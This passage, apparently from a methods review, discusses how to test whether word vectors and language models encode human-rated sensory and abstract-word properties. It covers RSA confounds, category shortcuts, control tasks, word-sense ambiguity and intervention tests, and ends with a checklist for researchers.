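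Picturebook lowered GloVe's score on abstract words, much as Ridge lowered the scores in Wang's comparison, but the new method raised it. Whether pictures hurt performance on abstract words therefore seems to depend on the method used to add them. Replacing the linear mapping with two nonlinear layers, which let the pictures change the vectors more, raised the score to 0.65 for concrete words and lowered it to 0.50 for abstract ones.

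It is less clear that the gain for abstract words comes from visual information. Plain GloVe puts words that often occur together, such as "many" and "people", close to each other, while the adjusted vectors favour words with similar meanings. This difference alone would improve scores on a similarity test. The gain may also come partly from the captions rather than the photographs. The researchers did not test the adjusted vectors on the Binder ratings.

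### Abstract words occur in more varied contexts

The psychologist Paula Schwanenflugel and colleagues proposed in the 1980s that concrete words have strong links to a few contexts, while abstract words have weak links to many. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) cites their finding that a helpful context helps people understand abstract words more than it does concrete ones. A static vector combines all of a word's contexts, so it might describe an abstract word less precisely than a concrete one.

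Some evidence fits this. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) measured how much closer words are to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In BERT, the average was 0.52 for groups of concrete words and 0.34 for groups of abstract words. A version trained with pictures scored higher on both (0.62 and 0.42). But wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, scored slightly higher for abstract groups (0.54 against 0.50). The comparison also depends on the choice of groups, since a group such as fruit has clearer boundaries than most abstract groups.

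Ratings predicted from text vectors suggest a more specific explanation. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* (Utsumi, 2022) again used a neural network to predict the Binder ratings from skip-gram vectors, then correlated the predicted and real ratings separately for each word. Restricted range affects this measure less because it depends on how ratings vary across a word's attributes, not across words.

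Utsumi divided the words using a separate set of concreteness ratings, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). The average correlation was 0.755 for the 116 words rated below 3 and 0.740 for the rest, so the text vectors did no worse on the more abstract words. Moving the dividing line to 4 reversed the order, with averages of 0.716 for abstract words and 0.762 for concrete ones. The predictions were the same both times, so the 98 words rated between 3 and 4 must have averaged only about 0.67.

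Words with middling concreteness ratings were therefore the hardest to predict. Utsumi notes that words with both a concrete and an abstract sense tend to get such ratings. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) points out that figurative use can change how concrete a word is, although ratings of words alone and in context usually agree. Static vectors mix a word's senses, so the main problem may be ambiguity rather than abstractness. Nobody has tested this on these 98 words.

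### People learn abstract words differently

Several theories hold that people learn concrete and abstract meanings from different sources. According to Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, people store concrete words both verbally and as mental images, but abstract words only verbally. If so, text vectors should represent abstract words especially well. Brain imaging offers some support for the theory, because abstract words activate language areas in the left hemisphere more strongly than concrete words do.

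Lawrence Barsalou argues instead that people understand both kinds of words by mentally re-creating situations, including how those situations feel. "Justice", for example, might bring to mind a courtroom. As this theory predicts, people tend to mention social situations and inner states when they list properties of abstract words. Utsumi objects that pictures alone could hardly teach anyone what "democracy" means. Children often hear "dog" when a dog is in front of them, but people rarely hear "democracy" while voting.

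A third theory, "words as social tools", gives more weight to language as a social activity. Other people explain abstract words to us and use them to do things such as promise or persuade.

Two findings count against the idea that text lacks much of the emotional and social experience behind abstract words. Utsumi (2020) found that text vectors predict the emotion ratings of abstract words comparatively well. Also, if text lacked this information, human ratings of abstract properties should be especially useful for explaining brain activity that language models don't explain. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) tested this in seven people by comparing the language model LLaMA2-7B with SCRIBE, a set of interpretable semantic properties. The brain activity explained by the ten most concrete properties overlapped more with what the model explained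 than the activity explained by the ten most abstract ones. But the abstract properties did not explain significantly more of the remaining activity than the concrete ones did, though seven people may be too few to detect a small difference.

### Can abstract words borrow pictures?

According to the indirect grounding view, people link abstract words to experience through concrete words. Someone who has never heard the word "love" during a kiss can still connect the word to kissing, because "love" and "kiss" often occur together in language.

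In his 2022 experiment, Utsumi built this idea into a set of vectors. A concrete word's image vector was the average of 20 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For an abstract word w, the program took the 300 words with the closest text vectors, chose the ten closest concrete words among them, and averaged their image vectors:

g(w) = [v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(w₁₀)] / 10

The ten words for "evening" included "dinner", "dusk", "candlelight" and "sunset". If none of the 300 words was concrete, the abstract word had no image vector.

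Utsumi trained the network on text and image vectors together and compared this method with several alternatives. For each test, a whole cluster of related words was left out of training, so the network could not copy a word's ratings from its close neighbours. The table shows average correlations within words, with the dividing line at 3.

| Input | Picture information for abstract words | 116 abstract words | 417 concrete words |
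|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures | From related concrete words | 0.772 | 0.742 |
| Text and pictures | From pictures tagged with the word itself | 0.764 | 0.744 |
| Text and pictures | None | 0.762 | 0.734 |
| Text only | None | 0.755 | 0.740 |
| Pictures only | From related concrete words | 0.626 | 0.490 |
| Pictures only | From pictures tagged with the word itself | 0.536 | 0.475 |

Borrowed pictures gave the best results for abstract words, and their advantage over every other method was statistically significant. Restricted range is not a concern, because every method was tested on the same words and ratings. The gain was largest for categories such as periods of time, sounds and movements from place to place, and there was none for emotions.

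But the advantage over an abstract word's own pictures is only 0.008, and the training procedure could easily produce a difference of that size. In the third and fourth rows, abstract words have no picture information, yet the scores differ by 0.007. Utsumi attributes this gap to training the network on concrete and abstract words together.

Borrowing pictures also let each abstract word's vector draw on up to 200 pictures instead of 20, which makes the average less noisy. The method had a further advantage because Utsumi chose the numbers 300 and ten for giving the smallest errors on the same set of words. With the line at 4, the method was no longer significantly better than giving abstract words no pictures (0.731 against 0.729).

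The gain is much larger in the pictures-only rows, from 0.536 to 0.626. Much of this gain may come from the text vectors, which the program used to choose the related words. The experiment supports indirect grounding as a way to find better pictures for abstract words, but it is weak evidence that people learn abstract words this way.

### How much agreement comes from concreteness itself?

People and word vectors may also agree partly because both separate concrete words from abstract ones. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 German nouns. Forty people saw the nouns three at a time and picked the odd one out, together covering all 9,880 possible triplets. Two words counted as similar if people often left them together. Nobody mentioned concreteness during this task.

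The researchers then removed concreteness from the vectors. They fitted a regression on other words to predict each number in a vector from the word's concreteness, and subtracted the prediction. Before concreteness was removed, the RSA correlation with people's choices was 0.53 for skip-gram, 0.37 for a large version of BERT and 0.14 for GPT-2. Removing it lowered the correlations by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent for skip-gram. Removing word frequency, length or similarity in spelling lowered them by less than 7.6 per cent.

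Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness drives the agreement to a substantial degree, though by their figures about four-fifths of the agreement remains without concreteness. The choice of words probably made concreteness more important than usual. All 40 came from the group of related nouns with the widest spread of concreteness, and the researchers deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. Word length varied much less, and this restricted range gave it little chance to matter, which again favoured concreteness. Whether the effect is as large for a more typical set of words remains untested.

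The result is still a reason for caution about scores computed over all the Binder words. More than a third of the word pairs consist of a concrete and an abstract word. Shahmohammadi and colleagues found that a linear regression on GloVe vectors predicts concreteness ratings with a correlation of 0.85, so text vectors clearly contain this distinction. A match with the vision ratings over all pairs may therefore partly show that the vectors separate "dog" from "truth", and be weaker evidence that they separate visible things from one another. Analysing the two groups separately, as Wang and colleagues did, removes most of this effect but also restricts the range of the ratings.

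### How people and models describe abstract words

Ratings show what people say about an abstract word when asked about a particular property. In the main part of their 2026 study, Chlapanis and colleagues instead left the choice of properties open. They gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns from an earlier experiment with German speakers and asked for four properties of each. Another model sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counts as sensory or motor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association.

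| | Internal states and emotion | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers also correlated the share of each category across words to see whether models mention emotions for the same words as people do. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97. Using human coders instead of a model made almost no difference.

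In a second experiment with English materials, all 21 models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, with an average correlation of 0.44 for 119 concrete words and 0.26 for 235 abstract words. Agreement between people was 0.92 for both, so noisier human answers cannot explain the difference. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that the two kinds of words really differ. But even the best result on concrete words, 0.53, is far below 0.92, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far when they call the gap between models and people specific to abstract concepts.

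The models seem to have the relevant information. For 93 words that appeared in both the rating task and the first experiment, their ratings reached 78 per cent of the human agreement, but the properties they chose freely reached only 32 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Given the same prompt, the version of Qwen3 8B without this training reached 0.45 and the assistant version reached 0.36. Both still gave far more verbal associations than people did.

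## What can a high or a low score fail to show?

A high score can come from something other than the property named on the rating scale, and vectors that encode the property well can still score low. Restricted range explains some low scores, and RSA correlations are small even for good vectors. The problems in this section remain after a researcher accounts for both.

### Words that make different properties vary together

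RSA compares only distances, not the dimensions that produced them, so two systems can get a high score with no feature in common. For example, one system might respond only to how shiny things are and another only to their shape. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems produce similar distances for these objects. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and tests how far such coincidences can raise the score.

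Researchers trained one copy of the image network VGG-16 on ordinary photographs in ten categories. For other copies, they added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. These copies learned to classify by the pixel alone, so their accuracy was almost perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

The researchers then chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the pixel network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. With unrelated pixel positions, the score was much lower. They repeated the experiment with brain activity in place of the ordinary network, using a small white patch instead of a pixel for the monkey data.

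| Compared with | Categories | Position of the added mark | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 10 | Follows distances in that network | Close to that of two ordinary networks |
| Monkey visual cortex | 8 | Follows distances in the monkeys' brain activity | Not significantly different from an ordinary network's (p = 0.38) |
| Human visual cortex | 6 | Follows a tree of categories | Not significantly different from an ordinary network's (p = 0.65) |

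The p-values come from *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the paper. The human result is the most worrying, because the researchers placed the pixels without using the brain data. They only put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, and the pixels for faces away from those for bodies, and this was enough to match a network trained on real photographs.

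Word lists have the same tree-like structure. Animals differ from tools in shape, movement, sound and use, and both differ from abstract words. Vectors that encoded only this tree would match the ratings for many properties. Researchers who use the Binder norms do know which scale produced one of the two tables, which is an advantage over comparing a network with a brain. Dujmović and colleagues recommend RSA for this kind of comparison, where one table is built from an explicit hypothesis. But the match can still come from another property that varies with the chosen one.

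They acknowledge that their experiments show such confounds can produce high scores, not that this happened in any published comparison. The closest thing to a reply from users of RSA is *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* by Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who include Kriegeskorte. It responds to a broader critique by Bowers and others of neural networks as models of human vision. Golan and colleagues accept that tests on large collections of natural pictures risk inconclusive results, because the collections weren't designed to separate competing explanations. They want to use both these tests and controlled experiments, because controlled experiments depend on their designers' assumptions and may miss how a system copes with realistic conditions.

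In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues were surprised that so few commentators discussed confounds. They also cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's finding that RSA scores between networks and brains fall sharply when researchers alter the pictures to test a specific theory. This suggests that at least some of the original agreement depended on the choice of pictures.

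Both sides see value in "controversial stimuli", examples for which competing models make different predictions. For word vectors, these could be pairs of words for things that look alike but belong to different categories, or the reverse. A snake looks more like a rope than like a tortoise, but the snake and the tortoise are both reptiles. If the vectors encode shape as well as category, "snake" should be closer to "rope" than the words for other animals are. A few hundred such pairs would test this better than thousands of pairs like "dog" and "hammer", which differ in almost everything.

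A score can depend on which words are compared, so repeating the comparison on a different list also helps. In one simulation, Dujmović and colleagues applied the same two mathematical functions to two sets of 100 points. The distances between points under one function closely matched those under the other for one set, but matched poorly for the other set. Even if meaning consists of relations among internal states, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, two systems can have similar relations for one list of words and different relations for another.

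### Predicting faces from "animal"

Learned mappings have a similar weakness. A hypothetical mapping might use the vectors only to tell whether a word names an animal. It would then predict the average animal rating for every animal and the average object rating for every object.

| Word | Face | Living movement | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| horse | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| goose | 3 | 4 | 1 |
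| snake | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| hammer, spoon, kettle, chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with the predictions** | **0.94** | **0.99** | **0.65** |

The mapping has excellent scores for faces and movement and a respectable one for fur, but it can't tell a dog from a snake. For predictions like these, the squared correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that lies between categories:

r² = variance between categories / total variance

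For faces this is 32/36, or 0.89, and its square root is 0.94. A researcher can calculate this figure from the ratings alone. A mapping that scores no higher is no evidence that the vectors encode more than the category.

The mappings described earlier use more than broad categories. A mapping that could only tell that a word was an animal would rank the right one of the 30 animals in the Binder norms first about once in 30 attempts, and the BERT mapping that Chersoni and colleagues tested found the right word far more often. But a ranking based on whole profiles does not show which attributes distinguished the right word from the others.

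In 2018 Sommerauer and Fokkens tested features that cut across categories. The title of their paper gives an example: firearms and tigers are dangerous, but kitchen knives and zebras are not. Each group contains an animal and an artefact, so category alone cannot separate them. The researchers also asked people to confirm which things lacked a feature, which avoids treating a gap in a feature list as evidence that the feature is absent. They then compared trained classifiers with a method that used only the similarity between whole vectors. If a classifier succeeds where overall similarity fails, the vectors probably encode something specific to the feature. Their results suggested that the vectors encoded whether something is dangerous, but not its colour.

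Ratings allow a similar test within categories. The researcher subtracts the average for animals from every animal's real and predicted ratings, does the same for the other categories, and correlates the remaining differences across all categories together. Pooling the categories matters because each one is small. With 30 animals, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.36.

Leaving out one word at a time distorts this test. In the example, the average Face rating of the other three animals is 3.67 when "dog" is left out and 4.33 when "goose" is. A mapping that used only the category would predict a lower rating for the dog than for the goose, although the dog's actual rating is higher, and its correlation within animals would be −1. To avoid this, the researcher can hold out several animals together and compare predictions only within that group.

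Grand and colleagues' semantic projection already avoids category shortcuts, because it compares things only within a category.

### Well-encoded properties with low scores

Distances depend mostly on whatever varies most in the vectors. In the earlier example, doubling the numbers for vision would lower the RSA scores of all other properties without removing any information. Training alone can produce this kind of imbalance, at least in small networks.

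Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both correctly on new lists, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the layer just before the output. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

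They then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that each computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances, so changing the distance measure would not fix the problem.

It is hard to predict which properties will dominate. In some of the image experiments, simpler networks gave more weight to colour, which was the easiest feature to learn. Networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, gave more weight to shape, although they too learned colour first. For word vectors, Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that a word's frequency biases its cosine similarity to other words. A low RSA score for brightness could therefore arise partly because word frequency affects the distances.

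Two networks can also give identical answers but have different distances between their internal vectors. Suppose the middle layer of a network stores the size and loudness of three things: "piano" is (4, 3), "violin" is (1, 3) and "sofa" is (4, 1). The piano is 3 from the violin and 2 from the sofa. If we divide every size by ten and multiply the weights applied to it by ten, the output stays the same. But the piano is now 0.3 from the violin and still 2 from the sofa, so its nearest neighbour has changed from the sofa to the violin.

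In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weighted sums, for which they could describe every solution to a task mathematically. Many solutions allow almost any pattern of similarities in the middle layer. In one, the researchers arranged the items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. When they moved gradually through such solutions, the RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably while the answers stayed the same.

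The pattern of similarities was fixed in only two kinds of solution. Networks with the smallest possible weights all had one pattern, and networks with the smallest possible internal activity and output weights all had another. Braun and colleagues found that random noise in the weights favours the second kind, but that good performance on new data favours neither. Their mathematics shows that two networks can perform the same task without their distances agreeing, but it does not show how often ordinary training leads to either kind of solution.

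Other work gives more reason to think the problem can be corrected. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also states that information irrelevant to the task can dominate a raw RSA score, but it reports that networks trained on hard enough tasks share a common core of similarities, which a corrected comparison can reveal. Reweighting the dimensions is one such correction. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes software for doing this and for testing the fitted weights on new data.

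A simpler check is to measure how much a property contributes to the variation in the vectors, as Lampinen and colleagues did. The researcher reverses the usual regression and predicts each word's vector from its rating:

share = 1 − Σ‖vᵢ − pᵢ‖² / Σ‖vᵢ − m‖²

Here vᵢ is the actual vector of word i, pᵢ is the vector predicted from its rating, and m is the average vector. If a mapping recovers the Bright ratings well but Bright accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the vectors, a low RSA score is unsurprising. However, different attributes can account for some of the same variation, because their ratings are correlated.

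Compressing the vectors before a comparison can make the problem worse. Lampinen and colleagues reduced their networks' final layer to its main directions of variation. With two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but it was at chance for the hard one until they kept at least four. This is less of a risk with Chersoni's 30 components, because partial least squares chooses directions related to the ratings.

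### Control tasks for learned mappings

A powerful mapping can score high by memorizing the ratings instead of using information in the vectors. A BERT-large vector has 1,024 numbers, so a linear regression can fit any set of 534 ratings exactly, including random ones.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this problem, the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the word's vectors in different sentences. Random labels say nothing about language, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

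selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In tests of how well probes could identify parts of speech, a small neural network was about as accurate as a linear probe. But it was much better at learning random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, was lower.

This exact test would add little to most studies of the Binder norms. Hewitt and Liang's probes could reuse memorised labels because the same words occurred in both the training and test sentences. In the Binder norms, each word usually has one vector, and the researcher tests the mapping on words left out of training. No mapping can predict a random rating for a new word, except by luck. Shuffling the ratings is still a useful check, since a score clearly above zero would reveal a mistake in separating the training and test words.

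The original problem returns when a study uses several contextual vectors per word. If some sentences with "dog" are in the training set and others are in the test set, the mapping can reproduce the rating it learned for that word. All the sentences for a word need to be in the same set.

A better control for the Binder norms would be an invented scale based on categories. The researcher gives each category a random average, such as 4.1 for animals, 0.6 for tools and 2.9 for foods, and adds random differences between the words in each category. Differences between categories should account for the same share of the variation in the invented ratings as in the real ones. The researcher then fits the same type of mapping to both scales.

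Suppose the mapping reaches 0.80 for Face and 0.74 for the invented scale. The invented scale has no meaning, so the mapping can predict a new word's value only from the word's category. Most of the score for Face could also come from category, and only the remaining 0.06 suggests anything more specific. A small difference would not prove that the vectors lack information about faces, because the test has little chance of detecting anything beyond category if nearly all the variation in the ratings lies between categories.

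An untrained network is also a useful control because it shows what a probe can recover without any learning by the network. In Lampinen's experiment, a linear probe recovered the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The feature was one of the inputs, and the random weights had preserved it. Similarly, an untrained BERT receives the pieces that make up each word. An ending such as "-ness" might be enough for a mapping to classify a word as abstract and predict a low rating for vision.

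The opposite mistake is to use a mapping that is too weak or that needs more training words than are available, like the ordinary regression in Turton's comparison. Limiting a mapping too strictly to avoid memorisation could hide information in the vectors, so it is best to report results for several mappings with their controls.

### Which sense of the word?

Binder and colleagues did not release the sentences that showed raters which sense of a word to rate, so other researchers cannot give a language model the same context. Static and averaged vectors also mix a word's senses.

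The resulting error can be large. Suppose that "bat" means the animal in a share p of a model's sentences and the club in the rest. If a and b are the average vectors for the two senses, the average over all the sentences is pa + (1 − p)b. A linear mapping f then predicts

f(pa + (1 − p)b) = p · f(a) + (1 − p) · f(b)

If the correct ratings for living movement are 5 for the animal and 0 for the club, and p is 0.3, the prediction is 1.5. A rater whose sentence was about the animal would give it 5, so the prediction is wrong by 3.5 points even though the mapping is perfect for each sense. The formula is exact for averaged BERT vectors but only a rough guide for skip-gram or GloVe.

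Trott and Bergen cite estimates that between 7 and 15 per cent of English words have unrelated meanings and up to 84 per cent have several related ones. Their norms for 112 ambiguous words in context include separate ratings for a furry bat, a fruit bat and a wooden bat. The final ratings come from 283 students, with at least ten ratings per sentence on each of the 11 Lancaster scales.

Researchers have found that ratings of a word without context mostly reflect its more common sense, which also tends to be the more concrete one. The Lancaster ratings for "table" therefore probably describe the piece of furniture better than a table of data. A vector trained on text where the abstract sense is frequent can differ from these ratings and still represent the word's use correctly.

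The size of the problem depends on the type of ambiguity. Unrelated meanings of a word differed more in their sensory and motor ratings than related meanings did. The distance between two uses of a word in these ratings also helped predict how closely related people judged the uses to be, even after Trott and Bergen controlled for the corresponding distance in a language model. The ratings therefore capture differences between senses that the model's distances miss.

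These norms also allow a stricter test of contextual vectors. A researcher can use the vectors to predict how a word's ratings change from one sentence to another, then compare the prediction with the change in people's ratings. The word stays the same, so its spelling and overall frequency cannot explain a correct prediction. A change in category still could, as when "bat" means the animal in one sentence and the wooden club in the other, so pairs of sentences that use the word in the same sense are especially useful. The norms' main drawbacks are that they cover few words and have no scales for emotion, space or social life.

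For the Binder norms, the simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis without the words that have several dictionary senses. If the scores rise, ambiguity caused part of the original error. They probably will, since Turton and colleagues' predictions improved when they chose sentences that used each word in the matching sense.

### Presence is not use

A mapping can find a property in a model's vectors even if the model does not use it. In an extreme case, the untrained network in Lampinen's experiment contained the easy feature but could not yet use it. In a more practical case, the smaller Gemma model in Chlapanis's experiment contained sensory information that its ratings did not reflect.

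Some researchers reserve the word "representation" for information that a system uses. Van den Bosch and colleagues mention this stricter meaning and a weaker one, in which the activity only has to provide information. Correlations with human ratings can establish only the weaker claim. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* similarly argues that standard scores for comparing networks cannot show whether the networks share internal mechanisms or only have indistinguishable overall outputs.

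To test for use, a researcher has to change the vectors inside a working model and measure its behaviour. One method removes a property. If u is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of brightness, the new vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

For example, if v is (5, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 and v′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u. The researcher then asks the model whether snow or charcoal is brighter. If its answers about brightness get worse but its answers about weight or sound do not, the model probably used that direction to answer the brightness questions. Removing a random direction is a useful comparison because any damage to the vectors might make the answers worse.

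If the answers stay the same, the model may not use brightness, or the same information may be present in another direction or layer. A change in the answers can also be misleading. The direction for Face overlaps with the one for "animal", so removing the Face direction may affect answers about faces only because it also removes the information that a dog is an animal.

Another method changes the property instead of removing it. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average vector for inputs without a feature from the average for inputs with it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without affecting its answers about the hard one, and vice versa. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change because that feature accounted for less of the variation. In this network, a feature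 with little influence on the distances fully controlled one output.

Interventions that put one system's activity into another are harder to interpret. Bowers and colleagues discuss experiments in which Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of an image network with transformed recordings from human brains. The network still recognised objects better than chance, which Sexton and Love took as evidence of similar representations. But accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 10 in one experiment and from about 58 to below 2 in another. Bowers and colleagues also object that, if shape and texture vary together in the pictures, information about shape in the brain might have driven a network that relies on texture, a confound that the intervention does not remove.

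A program built on the vectors may not use a property even when it is easy to recover from them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' final layers to predict a label that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when each predicted the label weakly, but mainly on the easy one when each predicted it strongly. A good mapping score for brightness therefore shows that a classifier could use brightness, but predicting whether it will also requires knowing what else in the vectors would help with the task.

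### Checklist for a new study

- **Words:** Does the result hold for a second list, or for pairs like "snake" and "rope" that separate the property from the category?
- **Categories:** How well would category averages alone predict the ratings, and does the score stay above zero within categories?
- **Low RSA scores:** Does a learned mapping also fail? If it succeeds, the property is present but has little influence on the distances.
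- **Ties:** If many words have the same rating, did the researchers use a suitable rank correlation? Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. It is as quick to compute as ordinary Spearman and does not favour tied distances.
- **Controls:** What did the same mapping score with shuffled ratings, an invented category scale and vectors from an untrained model?
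- **Separation:** Did all the vectors for a word stay in either the training set or the test set?
- **Senses:** Do the ratings and the vectors describe the same sense of each word?
- **Use:** If the study claims that a model uses a property, did the researchers change that property and measure the model's behaviour?
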